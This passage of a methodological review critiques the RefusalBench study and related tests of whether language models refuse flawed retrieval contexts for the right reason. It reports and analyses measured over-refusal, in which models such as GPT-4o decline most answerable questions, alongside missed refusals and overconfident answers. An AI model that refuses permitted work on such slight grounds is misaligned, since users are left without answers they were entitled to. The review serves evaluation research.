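Here *p_o* is the share of items on which the two judges agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the single-passage set, kappa ranged from 0.06 for Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-4o to 0.44 for GPT-4o and Nova-Pro, with a mean of 0.19. On the ten-passage set, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 for the pairs without Nova-Pro, which rejected too few items for the calculation to work.

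Muhamed and colleagues conclude from these poor values that the models apply fundamentally different standards of quality, but kappa can be low even when two verifiers nearly always agree, if both pass almost everything. Suppose one verifier rejects 1 of 100 items, and another rejects that item and 12 more. They agree on 88 items, but chance would give about 86, so kappa is only 0.13. The two could have the same standards and differ only in how strictly they apply them.

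### What the filter let through

Some flaws were harder to produce than others. On the single-passage set, 72.5% of verdicts on ambiguity items were passes, compared with at least 92.8% for every other kind. On the ten-passage set, missing information had the same 72.5% pass rate, presumably because the generator has to remove a fact everywhere it appears. False premises, which require changing only the question, were the easiest there, at 97.1%. High-intensity items often had higher pass rates than low-intensity ones, because a blatant flaw is easier to write than a subtle one that leaves the answer intact.

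Muhamed and colleagues selected 1,600 of the surviving single-passage items, with 400 from each author and similar numbers of each flaw. The ten-passage set has 1,506 items and a much less even mix.

| Kind of flaw | Single passage: answer | Single passage: refuse | Ten passages: answer | Ten passages: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 90 | 140 | 85 | 79 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 187 | 101 | 239 |
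| Missing information | 92 | 184 | 47 | 161 |
| False premise | 94 | 185 | 177 | 350 |
| Granularity mismatch | 93 | 184 | 26 | 149 |
| Epistemic mismatch | 77 | 184 | 14 | 78 |
| Total | 536 | 1,064 | 450 | 1,056 |

False premises make up 527 of the 1,506 ten-passage items, or 35%. This imbalance reflects how easily models can write and approve each type of flaw. It doesn't measure how often users encounter each type, although Muhamed and colleagues call the imbalance "naturalistic".

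A model's overall score depends on the mix of flaws in the test set, so it can differ between the single-passage and ten-passage sets even if the model handles each kind of flaw equally well in both. If the share of false premises that a model refuses with the right reason rises by ten percentage points, its overall refusal accuracy on the ten-passage set rises by 3.3 points. The same improvement on epistemic mismatches adds only 0.7 points. On the single-passage set, either improvement adds about 1.7 points.

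The item counts also overstate how much independent data the sets contain. The 1,600 single-passage items come from only 100 questions, so each question appears in about 16 versions. A model that misreads one passage may fail several versions of the same question. Muhamed and colleagues report standard errors below two percentage points for refusal accuracy, but these would be too small if the calculation treated the versions as independent.

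The procedure is cheap to repeat. Computing for the whole project, including tests of more than 30 models, cost less than $10,000. The main argument for generating a test set this way is that testers can make new items if they suspect that models have trained on the published ones.

### The human audit

One annotator with expertise in computational linguistics checked a sample of 180 items from each set, ten for every combination of flaw and intensity. All four models had already approved these items. To pass, an item had to follow its lever, reach the intended intensity, contain the intended flaw and read reasonably well. The annotator also had to agree that a competent, cautious model would give the expected response. The pass rate was 93.1% for the single-passage set and 88.3% for the ten-passage set.

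These rates are encouraging but not conclusive. Like the verifiers, the annotator saw the lever and the intended flaw before judging, and a single annotator's judgments can't show how often a second expert would have disagreed. The sample is also small, so for the ten-passage set, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 83% to 92%. If the sample is representative, about 160 of the 1,506 items would fail the audit. Not all of these would have a wrong label, because an item could also fail for awkward wording or for departing from its lever.

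Ambiguity had the lowest pass rate in both sets, at 88.3% for single passages and 83.3% for ten. With 30 pass-or-fail judgements, 26 passes would give 86.7% and 27 would give 90%, so the first figure must contain a small error.

Muhamed and colleagues write that their pass rates exceed human agreement on two established datasets, MNLI (85.5%) and SNLI (89.0%), but the 88.3% pass rate for the ten-passage set is below the SNLI figure. The comparison is also loose, since it is easier for one annotator to approve an existing label than for two people to arrive at the same label independently.

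### What a tested model sees

The test prompt also defines every refusal code and gives an example of each. A deployed assistant would not normally have a list of possible flaws, so the scores probably measure how well a model does with a checklist. It may well notice fewer flaws without one.

Missing information comes last in the order of precedence, which matters for some items. For example, one item in the catalogue asks for a company-wide dress code, but the context says only that engineers need safety shoes and sales staff must wear suits. As in the salary case, the correct code is granularity mismatch, and a model that answers "missing information" gets no credit for its reason.

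The prompt for the ten-passage set has an additional instruction to examine the question and every passage for linguistic problems before answering, and not to ignore or filter out problematic language. At least half of the passages are irrelevant by design, and ignoring a confusing but irrelevant passage is usually right. A model that follows the instruction literally might refuse because of a language problem in an irrelevant passage. If a model does worse on this set, the number of passages may be only part of the cause, because the prompt, the length of the answers, the marking and the mix of flaws also differ.

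## Test results on noticing a flaw and naming it

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models in June and July 2025 and give the most detail for nine, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and DeepSeek. Claude-4-Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on single passages. It refused 73.0% of the flawed items and gave the right reason. On ten passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

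| Model | Single passage: answer accuracy | Single passage: refusal accuracy | Ten passages: answer accuracy | Ten passages: refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 57.7% | 73.0% | 67.3% | 36.1% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 55.1% | 67.5% | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| Nova-Pro | 57.2% | 57.8% | 19.1% | 35.5% |
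| o4-mini | 71.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 51.8% | 10.4% | 39.9% |
| Nova-Premier | 59.8% | 47.9% | 68.0% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 46.3% | 63.8% | 27.8% |

Muhamed and colleagues treat 80% as excellent, and no model reached that level on any of these measures. Claude-4-Sonnet had the highest average of answer accuracy and refusal accuracy on both sets, with 65.3% on single passages and 51.7% on ten passages.

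### Results for each kind of flaw

On average, the nine models mostly answered items with some kinds of flaw and mostly refused items with other kinds for the wrong reason.

| Kind of flaw | Single passage: answered | Single passage: right reason | Single passage: wrong reason | Ten passages: answered | Ten passages: right reason | Ten passages: wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 31.4% | 18.5% | 32.4% | 37.9% | 29.7% |
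| Contradiction | 12.3% | 82.7% | 5.0% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 13.6% |
| Missing information | 11.5% | 88.1% | 0.4% | 56.9% | 28.7% | 14.4% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 53.2% | 42.5% | 11.9% | 53.3% | 34.8% |
| Granularity mismatch | 5.7% | 7.6% | 86.7% | 52.8% | 2.7% | 44.5% |
| Epistemic mismatch | 9.5% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 33.3% | 26.1% | 40.6% |

On single passages, the models answered only 5.7% of the cases with a granularity mismatch, so they nearly always noticed that something was wrong. But they gave the right reason in 7.6% of cases and blamed missing information in 81.9%. Claude-4-Sonnet gave the right reason most often, at 31.1%, while GPT-4o and the two Nova models never did.

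Ambiguity caused the opposite problem. The models answered 50.1% of the ambiguous single-passage items, so half the time they failed before they had to choose a reason for refusing. One of the levers for ambiguity produces the sentence "The senator phoned the governor before she entered the chamber" and then asks who entered the chamber. A model that replies "the senator" has picked one plausible reading and ignored the other. People often do this in conversation, usually without harm, which may be partly why models have trouble noticing this flaw.

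Models score highest on missing information when given single passages, but these scores are inflated because models also use this code as their default reason for refusing. GPT-4o gave the right reason for 98.2% of the missing-information items on single passages and 88.8% on ten passages, where no other model scored above 30.4%. However, GPT-4o also refused 89.1% of the answerable items on ten passages. A model that refuses almost everything and usually gives missing information as the reason will score well on this flaw even if it is poor at detecting it.

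More severe flaws generally led to more refusals. The average refusal rate on single passages rose by 47 percentage points from low to medium intensity, which is encouraging because the correct response changes from answering to refusing there. But o4-mini answered 35% of the high-intensity contradictions on single passages and only 15% of the medium ones. In one high-intensity lever, the passage says that a Dr. Lee died in 2019 and gave a lecture in 2024, and the question is whether Dr. Lee is alive. A model could easily pick out the death and answer "no".

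The single-passage headline scores do not quite match the published test set. Weighting Claude-4-Sonnet's score on each flaw by the number of items with that flaw gives a refusal accuracy of 67.4%, not the reported 73.0%, although the same calculation reproduces its ten-passage score exactly. Its reported ambiguity score of 39.4% is also impossible with the published set's 140 ambiguous items, since 55 correct would be 39.3% and 56 would be 40.0%. Getting 41 of 104 items correct would give 39.4%, and the other eight models' ambiguity scores also fit a total of 104 items.

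Muhamed and colleagues therefore probably scored the models on a version of the set with a different mix of flaws. With the published mix, all nine models would lose roughly 3 to 8 points. Claude-4-Sonnet would still be first, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### From one passage to ten

Claude-4-Sonnet's refusal accuracy was half as high with ten passages as with one, mostly because it answered more of the flawed items. With one passage, it refused 89.1% of the flawed items and gave the right reason in 82% of those refusals. With ten, it refused 53.0% and gave the right reason in 68% of those refusals. DeepSeek-R1 also refused fewer flawed items with ten passages (70.3%, down from 89.9%), but it named the flaws almost as well (67%, down from 69%).

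The mix of flaws explains very little of this drop. If Claude-4-Sonnet had kept its single-passage score on each kind of flaw, its refusal accuracy on the ten-passage mix would have been about 71%.

Contradictions and missing information account for much of the change between single passages and ten. The average share of contradictions that models answered instead of refusing rose from 12.3% to 44.2%, and for missing information it rose from 11.5% to 56.9%. Models gave the right reason for false premises about equally often, 53.2% of the time on single passages and 53.3% on ten. Scores on ambiguity improved from 31.4% to 37.9%.

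One explanation is the flaw's location. A false premise is in the question, so a model reads it no matter how many passages follow. In the ten-passage tests, the generators also had to put ambiguity in the question or spread it across the relevant passages, which made it easier to notice. But a model has to check all ten passages to notice that a fact is missing, and the two halves of a contradiction may be several passages apart.

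Answer format may also matter. Ten-passage answers are longer and cite their sources, so a model can easily report both sides of a conflict, which the marking scheme would probably count as an attempt to answer. Some of the 44.2% may therefore be reasonable replies. Partial answers to questions with missing information could also be reasonable, but the scores do not separate them from confident fabrications.

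Claude-4-Sonnet and Nova-Premier improved on some metrics in the ten-passage set, so Muhamed and colleagues overstate the result when they write that every model dropped substantially on all metrics. Claude-4-Sonnet's answer accuracy rose from 57.7% to 67.3%, even though the marking was stricter, and its false refusal rate fell from 32.2% to 26.4%. Nova-Premier changed in the same direction. Both models answered more often overall, which helped them on sound contexts and hurt them on flawed ones.

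Refusal accuracy varied less by subject than answer accuracy did. Average refusal accuracy ranged from about 33% in science to 40% in finance, while average answer accuracy ranged from about 38% in business and industry to 57% in law and government. Each field had only 20 original questions, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the variation.

### Models that refuse too much or too little

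GPT-4o and o4-mini had nearly the same refusal accuracy on single passages (51.8% and 52.0%), but users would see GPT-4o refuse far more often. It refused 62.8% of the answerable items and answered 4.3% of the flawed ones, while o4-mini refused 17.8% of the answerable items and answered 21.5% of the flawed ones.

| Model | Single passage: false refusal rate | Single passage: missed refusal rate | Ten passages: false refusal rate | Ten passages: missed refusal rate |
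|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 89.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 42.3% | 11.6% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 53.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 33.0% | 11.0% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 32.2% | 10.9% | 26.4% | 47.0% |
| Nova-Pro | 29.3% | 13.6% | 79.6% | 10.0% |
| Nova-Premier | 29.3% | 15.7% | 20.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5% | 15.0% | 28.7% | 47.1% |
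| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 32.9% | 47.9% |

The spread is even wider when models are given ten passages. Nova-Premier had the lowest false refusal rate, 20.7%, but answered 53.7% of the flawed items. Nova-Pro, from the same developer, matched Nova-Premier's false refusal rate on single passages but refused 79.6% of the answerable items when given ten.

Comparing a model's refusal rates on flawed and answerable items helps separate skill from caution. A program that ignored the documents and refused at random would refuse both at the same rate. On ten passages, GPT-4o refused 94.0% of the flawed items and 89.1% of the answerable ones, a difference of 4.9 percentage points, so its decisions were only slightly better than random. The difference was largest for Claude-4-Sonnet, at 26.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 had the best refusal accuracy on this set, but its difference was only 16.7 points because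 it also refused more than half of the answerable items.

The differences were much larger on single passages, from 32.9 points for GPT-4o to 60.7 for o4-mini. The nine models were therefore much worse at telling sound contexts from flawed ones in the ten-passage set, and a different cut-off for refusing could not have fixed this.

Muhamed and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates on single passages, meaning that models with fewer missed refusals tended to have more false ones. The nine pairs in the table give a stronger correlation, about −0.91, and the ten-passage pairs give −0.99. The published figure may differ because it includes some of the smaller models.

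The researchers conclude that models must choose between too much caution and too little. That is true for a model with a fixed ability to spot flaws. But a correlation across models does not show that reducing both kinds of error is impossible, and on single passages Claude-4-Sonnet made fewer of both than Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

Muhamed and colleagues write at one point that GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the unanswerable single-passage items, but its missed refusal rate of 4.3% implies that it refused 95.7%. The second figure is almost certainly correct, because dividing the refusal accuracy of 51.8% by 95.7% gives the category accuracy they report, 54.1%. Elsewhere they give 88.4% as the share of all items that GPT-4o refused, so they seem to have mislabeled that number when describing the unanswerable items.

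### What the false refusals measure

Every answerable item has a mild flaw, so the false refusal rates measure how easily a small defect leads a model to refuse, not how often it refuses when the documents are clean. All nine models had answered the original single-passage questions correctly, but with the mild flaws added they refused 34% of the answerable items on average.

This makes GPT-4o's 62.8% less alarming for someone with tidy documents. The figure may be quite relevant to a company whose manuals round numbers differently or use two names for the same product, but the share of real documents with such defects is unknown.

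Mild flaws also caused wrong answers. Muhamed and colleagues describe these as remarkably rare, under 3% of single-passage responses, but that total includes responses to all the flawed items, where no answer counts as correct or incorrect in this sense. GPT-4.1 answered 74.5% of the answerable items and was right on 60.9% of all answerable items, so about 18% of the answers it gave to them were wrong. Across the nine models, this share ranged from 11% to 19%. With ten passages, between 4% and 17% of the answers to answerable items failed the factuality test.

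Muhamed and colleagues name two causes of unnecessary refusals. First, models refuse over problems they could have resolved, such as a financial question about "banks" where the context makes the meaning clear, or a small difference between two numbers. Second, when a model is given several passages, irrelevant text masks clear text. In their example, a passage about a charging foul in sports confuses a model that should be reading about credit charges. They give no counts for either cause.

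The refusal codes that the models chose suggest that the first cause is an incomplete explanation. Models refused 34% of answerable single-passage items. They cited missing information on 21.0% of all such items, a false premise on 8.8%, contradiction on 2.2% and ambiguity on 1.7%. A model might detect an ambiguity and report it as missing information, but the most common reason given was that the answer was missing, even though these passages were designed to contain it.

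Some of the refusals for a false premise follow from the instructions. In one low-intensity lever, the question asks for the "CEO of InnoTech, the Google subsidiary", and the context names the CEO but does not mention Google. The expected response is the CEO's name, but a strict reader could refuse because an unsupported assumption counts as a false premise under the instructions.

Masking fits the ten-passage results somewhat better. With ten passages, models refused 6.9% of the answerable items on grounds of ambiguity, up from 1.7% with single passages. But the ten-passage prompt also included an instruction to examine every passage for linguistic problems, which could have caused the increase. Masking of this kind also explains only why models refuse too much, while the larger change with ten passages was that most models answered too many flawed items.

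### Whether noticing and naming are separate skills

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that selective refusal consists of two skills, detection and categorisation. The clearest evidence is that some models are good at one and poor at the other. On single passages, GPT-4.1 was slightly better than Claude-4-Sonnet at telling flawed items from answerable ones. Its refusal rate was 59.5 points higher on flawed items than on answerable ones, compared with 56.9 points for Claude-4-Sonnet. But GPT-4.1 gave the right reason in only 54% of its warranted refusals, while Claude-4-Sonnet did so in 82%.

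GPT-4o's high detection F1 comes largely from refusing so often, and its false refusals show that it did not identify flaws especially well. This makes it a weaker example of a model that can identify flaws without understanding them, though it is often cited as one.

The refusal codes also overlap, which is a more serious difficulty. One granularity lever pairs a question about how many arithmetic units each core of a processor has with a context that gives only the name of the laptop's chipset. Most people would say that the number of units is missing from the context. But the instructions reserve the missing-information code for contexts that contain nothing on the matter, so a model has to decide whether the chipset's name counts as relevant information. Another granularity lever pairs the source code of a sorting algorithm with the question of whether the algorithm is morally good. The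 instructions classify moral judgements as epistemic mismatch, but granularity comes earlier in the order of precedence.

Most naming errors on single passages involve the code "missing information." With the published mix of flaws, the nine models gave the right reason in about 62% of their warranted refusals. That figure would be 78% if "missing information" also counted as correct for granularity mismatches, and 94% if it counted for false premises and epistemic mismatches too. So the naming score mainly measures whether a model picks a more specific code when "missing information" would also make some sense.

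Muhamed and colleagues interpret heavy use of this code as a sign of shallow understanding. They may be right, but a model could understand that two salaries are not enough to calculate an average for fifty employees and still describe the problem as missing data. A short explanation in the model's own words would be better evidence, but the test does not allow one.

Overlap cannot explain everything, though, because on single passages DeepSeek-R1 gave the right reason for 74.4% of the false premises and Nova-Premier for 31.5%, with the same items and instructions. In an example of one lever for this flaw, the question is why John stopped attending meetings, but the context states that he has never attended any. A model that reports missing information here has overlooked the more useful fact that John never attended, and a user who trusted it might look for a document that explains why he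 stopped. The two models clearly differ in some ability, even if part of that ability is care in applying a ranked list of codes.

It seems reasonable to treat noticing and naming as separate when reading the scores, though this doesn't establish that they are separate abilities inside the model. The distinction is most useful for deciding what to fix. With the published mix, the nine models answered an average of 14% of the flawed single-passage items and gave the wrong reason for 33%, so naming was the larger problem. On ten-passage items, they answered 35% and gave the wrong reason for 28%.

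*HopRefusalBench* (2026), a newer test, also found that models had more trouble deciding to refuse than naming the flaw. It gave ten language models questions that require several linked searches and planted a flaw at the start, middle or end of the chain. When the models gave something like a refusal, they usually identified the correct reason. The test has three causes of refusal instead of six, which presumably makes naming easier, so it does not show that models have become better at naming flaws.

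In *HopRefusalBench*, every model did best on false premises and worst on underspecified questions. *RefusalBench* shows a similar contrast on single passages, where models answered only 4.3% of items with false premises but half of the ambiguous ones. Searching more often led a model away from a correct refusal than towards one.

### Stated confidence

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether models that sometimes miss flaws at least express some doubt. They ran the single-passage set again and asked for a confidence level with each response. Depending on the model, 73% to 99% of responses came with the highest level, "very confident" (90 to 100% sure). At that level, Claude-4-Sonnet was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%.

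| Model | Calibration error: all responses | Calibration error: answers | Calibration error: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.226 |
| Claude-4-Opus | 0.335 | 0.443 | 0.285 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.349 | 0.448 | 0.303 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.364 | 0.445 | 0.330 |
| o4-mini | 0.417 | 0.520 | 0.349 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.430 | 0.557 | 0.336 |
| Nova-Premier | 0.470 | 0.503 | 0.451 |
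| GPT-4o | 0.491 | 0.520 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.546 | 0.580 | 0.519 |

The calibration errors are large, but they provide little information beyond the accuracy scores. The models rated most of their responses "very confident", so the calibration error largely reflects how often a model was wrong. Claude-4-Sonnet has the lowest error mainly because it made the fewest mistakes. Because the stated confidence barely varies, a developer can't use it to pick out the responses that need checking.

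Muhamed and colleagues report that all nine models were better calibrated on refusals than on answers. This probably reflects the test set more than the models. Most of the test items are flawed, so refusing is often right, and many of the answers are wrong because they respond to flawed items.

A different mix of flawed and unflawed items could reverse the result. If half of the items were flawed and Claude-4-Sonnet kept its single-passage error rates, about 73% of its answers would be right, but only 60% of its refusals would be warranted and give the right reason. If it still said "very confident" every time, its refusals would be worse calibrated than its answers.

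### Newer models

There seem to be no published scores on this test for models released in 2026. The biology test of the same name includes newer models, and its scores are easy to mistake for scores on this one. Brkic and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of their biological prompts with the standard wording, and 91.7% of the benign ones. That result concerns only caution about dangerous topics.

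Refusing correctly over several searches was still hard for newer systems in August 2026, when the best score with search in *HopRefusalBench* was 42.9%. HopRefusalBench is scored differently from RefusalBench, so this figure is not directly comparable to DeepSeek-R1's 47.4%.

*FDARxBench* (2026), which asks questions about drug labels, reports both kinds of error for ten models.

| Model | False refusals: factual questions | False refusals: multi-step questions | Missed refusals |
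|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 11.1% | 17.4% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.9% | 34.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.3% | 33.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.7% | 30.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 36.6% | 1.3% |
| Average of all ten models | 17.4% | 28.2% | 3.4% |

Except for Claude Opus, the models in the table almost never answered a question they should have declined, but they refused about a third of the multi-step questions they could have answered. GPT-5.2 was no better in this respect than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Of the ten models, Claude Opus had the fewest false refusals but answered by far the most questions it should have declined. o4-mini showed a similar pattern on the single passages of RefusalBench.

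The missed refusal rates are probably low because the unanswerable questions in *FDARxBench* were easier to recognise than the planted flaws in RefusalBench. The low rates are weak evidence that newer models have solved the problem, because GPT-4o-mini and several small open models did just as well.

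## Fixed test sets compared with generated ones

How well a model seems to refuse depends partly on where the unanswerable questions come from. Most tests of selective refusal are fixed benchmarks, with items that never change. RefusalBench is a generated benchmark, so testers can create new items by applying its levers to other questions. Muhamed and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks don't measure selective refusal reliably because models memorise the items or exploit accidental patterns in them. If they are right, much of the other evidence on refusal is suspect.

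### From SQuAD 2.0 to GaRAGe

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang popularised the task in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. People wrote these questions to trick models. The model only has to choose between answering and abstaining, without giving a reason, and the flaws are not graded by severity, so researchers can learn little from a low score about what the model overlooked.

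Later sets often focused on a single flaw. AmbigQA (2020) has questions with several plausible answers, and FalseQA (2023) has questions that rest on a false assumption. A tester can combine such sets to cover more flaws, but the subjects and wording of the questions then change along with the flaw. A model that does worse on AmbigQA than on FalseQA may have trouble with ambiguity, or only with the subjects or wording of AmbigQA's questions.

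GaRAGe, which Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to a working RAG system. Besides the answerable questions used in RefusalBench, it has a subset that calls for "deflection", or declining to answer because the passages hold too little information. Muhamed and colleagues credit GaRAGe and AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, with showing that even frontier models struggle to refuse. However, they report no scores on the deflection subset, so their paper does not show whether a model that deflects well also refuses to answer when the passages contain planted flaws.

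UAEval4RAG (Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides a taxonomy and a procedure for writing unanswerable questions about any collection of documents, so a company could test an assistant on its own manuals. The procedure writes its questions from scratch, whereas RefusalBench starts from a question that the documents do answer. If a model fails on a damaged RefusalBench item, the tester can check how it handled the original, which isn't possible with a question written from scratch.

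### LIT-RAGBench and its rates of over-abstention

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a small fixed set built largely by hand. Three native Japanese speakers wrote 54 answerable questions with help from GPT-5, and two of the three independently reviewed every item. The questions concern invented companies, products and people, so a model cannot answer them from parametric knowledge. Each question comes with at least eight documents in random order, some of which share keywords with it but do not help answer it.

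Itai and colleagues created unanswerable items by removing all the relevant documents for the same 54 questions. They also edited documents by hand to make three items with contradictory evidence and three in which the retrieved text breaks off too early. GPT-5 then translated the full set of 114 questions into English.

They call false refusals "over-abstention". The table shows six of the 15 models they tested.

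| Model | Correct abstentions: Japanese | Correct abstentions: English | Over-abstention: Japanese | Over-abstention: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 93.3% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| o4-mini | 78.3% | 90.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% | 86.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

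Claude Sonnet 4 had the most correct abstentions and also the most needless ones, which looks like the usual trade-off between the two. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did badly on both measures in Japanese. Itai and colleagues suggest that weak models abstain because they cannot work out the answer, even when the documents contain it. Many of the answerable questions require arithmetic, tables or several linked facts, so needless abstention here partly reflects how hard the questions are.

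The testers split large tables into pieces and shuffled the pieces, as can happen in a real system. Nearly all models then failed to find the data, and they often abstained although the evidence was there. RefusalBench would not reveal this weakness, because its answerable items contain a mild flaw in the wording or the facts, not a badly split document.

The percentages are based on few questions. Claude Sonnet 4 over-abstained on 8 of 54 questions in Japanese and on 20 of the same 54 in English. The translation may have blurred some of the clues, or the model may be more cautious in English. All 15 models correctly abstained more often in English, but only nine also over-abstained more often, so neither explanation accounts for all the results.

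Results for single kinds of flaw are even less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised the conflict in all three contradictory items, but a model that spots only 37% of contradictions would do the same about 5% of the time. Of the 60 items that call for abstention, 54 have missing information, so LIT-RAGBench's abstention results mostly show how models handle that flaw.

### The same models on both tests

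The same versions of three models have results on both LIT-RAGBench and the ten-passage half of RefusalBench, so the results can be roughly compared. The table uses the English half of LIT-RAGBench.

| Model | LIT-RAGBench: correct abstentions | LIT-RAGBench: false refusals | RefusalBench: flawed items refused | RefusalBench: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% | 53.0% | 26.4% |
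| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 11.1% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.4% | 52.1% | 32.9% |

On RefusalBench, these models refused flawed items 19 to 27 percentage points more often than answerable ones. On LIT-RAGBench, the difference was 60 to 83 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest difference of these models on RefusalBench and the smallest on LIT-RAGBench.

The gap remains when only items with missing information are compared, so the mix of flaws cannot explain it by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 72% of the ten-passage RefusalBench items that had missing information. On LIT-RAGBench, it answered at most three of the 54 such items in either language.

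The most likely reason is that the information was removed in different ways. Itai and colleagues removed whole documents and left only unhelpful ones. The generators in RefusalBench usually remove a fact and leave the relevant text around it, which may well make the answer seem present. A model can also fill a gap about a well-known subject from memory, but not one about an invented company.

RefusalBench could also score models too harshly. If a generator deletes a fact from one passage but misses a copy in another, the model is right to answer but is marked wrong. Partial answers also count as missed refusals. Running RefusalBench's questions with every relevant passage removed would show how much of the gap comes from the way the passages are damaged, because the questions, prompt and marking would stay the same.

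### The theorem in favour of fresh items

Muhamed and colleagues support their case for generated tests with a theorem about measurement error. A tester can only try a sample of the items that a test could contain, so the measured score will differ a little from the model's average over all of them. The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that this error exceeds some tolerance, ε, at any point over several rounds of testing.

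A fixed set uses the same *n* items in every round. The true average may meanwhile move away from where it was at the start, and Δ is the largest such move, which the theorem calls "contamination drift". As long as Δ is smaller than ε, the probability of an error above ε is at most

$$2e^{-2n(\varepsilon-\Delta)^2}$$

A generated test draws *m* new items in each round from the current population of items. Over *R* rounds, the probability of an error above ε in at least one of them is at most

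$$2R\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Both formulas come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. The formula for fresh items has no drift term because each sample comes from the population the tester wants to measure at the time.

The published single-passage set has 1,600 items. With a tolerance of 0.05, or five percentage points, the theorem gives these limits:

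| Test | Drift | Probability of an error above 0.05 is at most |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of 1,600 items | 0 | 0.0007 |
| One fixed set of 1,600 items | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| One fixed set of 1,600 items | 0.05 | no limit (the formula gives 2) |
| Ten fresh sets of 1,600 items | any | 0.007 |

Without drift, the fixed set has the better guarantee because it risks an unlucky sample only once, while the generated test risks one ten times. The generated test also needs ten times as many items. It has an advantage only when there is drift, but that advantage then grows quickly.

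With 1,600 items, the guarantee for the fixed set disappears at a drift of about 0.035, rather than at 0.05 as Muhamed and colleagues suggest, because the formula's upper bound on the probability of failure exceeds 1 beyond that point. They also prove that a large drift makes failure likely. At a drift of 0.08, the fixed set is off by more than 0.05 with a probability of at least 89%. Between roughly 0.035 and 0.065, neither result is informative.

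Their sample-size formula for a fixed set is correct only if the drift is at most half of the tolerance ε, but they allow any drift below ε. The formula gives a minimum of (2/ε²) log(2/δ) items, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% probability of failure, that is about 2,950 items. At a drift of 0.03, the upper limit on the probability of failure with 2,950 items is 19%, and the tester would need about 4,600 items to bring it down to 5%.

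### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is meant to show what happens when models memorise a test, but its formulas keep the model fixed and change the population of items. A developer who trains a model on a published test changes the model, not the population of possible items.

Suppose a model gets half of all possible items right. Its developer then trains it on the 1,600 published items, and it memorises them without improving on any others. It now scores 100% on the published set but still 50% on new items. The population of items has not changed, so the drift is zero. If the theorem applied, the probability of an error above 0.05 would be at most 0.0007, but the actual error is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the fixed set because the model's behaviour now depends on which items the tester chose.

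Muhamed and colleagues try to include this case by writing that the population may shift as models learn to exploit particular items. This weakens their argument, because fresh items drawn from a population that models have learned to exploit would reproduce the inflated score.

How they apply the result to RefusalBench is also a problem. They define the population as whatever the levers produce, and they count the stability of this procedure as an advantage. But if the procedure stays the same, there is no drift, and a fixed set drawn from it has the better guarantee, as the first row of the table shows. If real documents change instead, the levers do not change with them, so new items from the old levers would miss the drift just as a fixed set would.

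The practical conclusion still holds without a theorem about drift, because a model cannot have memorised items that did not exist when its training ended. If a model has memorised a fifth of a fixed set and gets half of everything else right, it scores 60% on that set and 50% on fresh items, and the tester can see the difference.

Even this argument requires independent items, and the 1,600 items come from only 100 original questions. If the tester wants to know how a model handles questions in general, the cautious approach is to treat the average for each original question as one observation. The sample size is then 100, and at a tolerance of 0.05 the formula gives an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability of failure, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering that limit to 5% would require a tolerance of nearly 14 percentage points.

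Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so the real error is probably much smaller. But some of that error comes from the choice of questions, and making more variants of the same 100 questions cannot remove that part. For fresh rounds, a tester needs new questions too, which the method allows because the levers work on any set of questions with documents that answer them.

### Whether models have memorised a refusal test

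RefusalBench states in its abstract that models "memorize test instances", but neither the main text nor the appendices report an experiment that tests this. The obvious experiment would compare a model's score on items that have been public for a while with its score on new items generated with the same levers. Testers could also compare models trained before and after a set came out, although the newer models may score higher simply because they are better.

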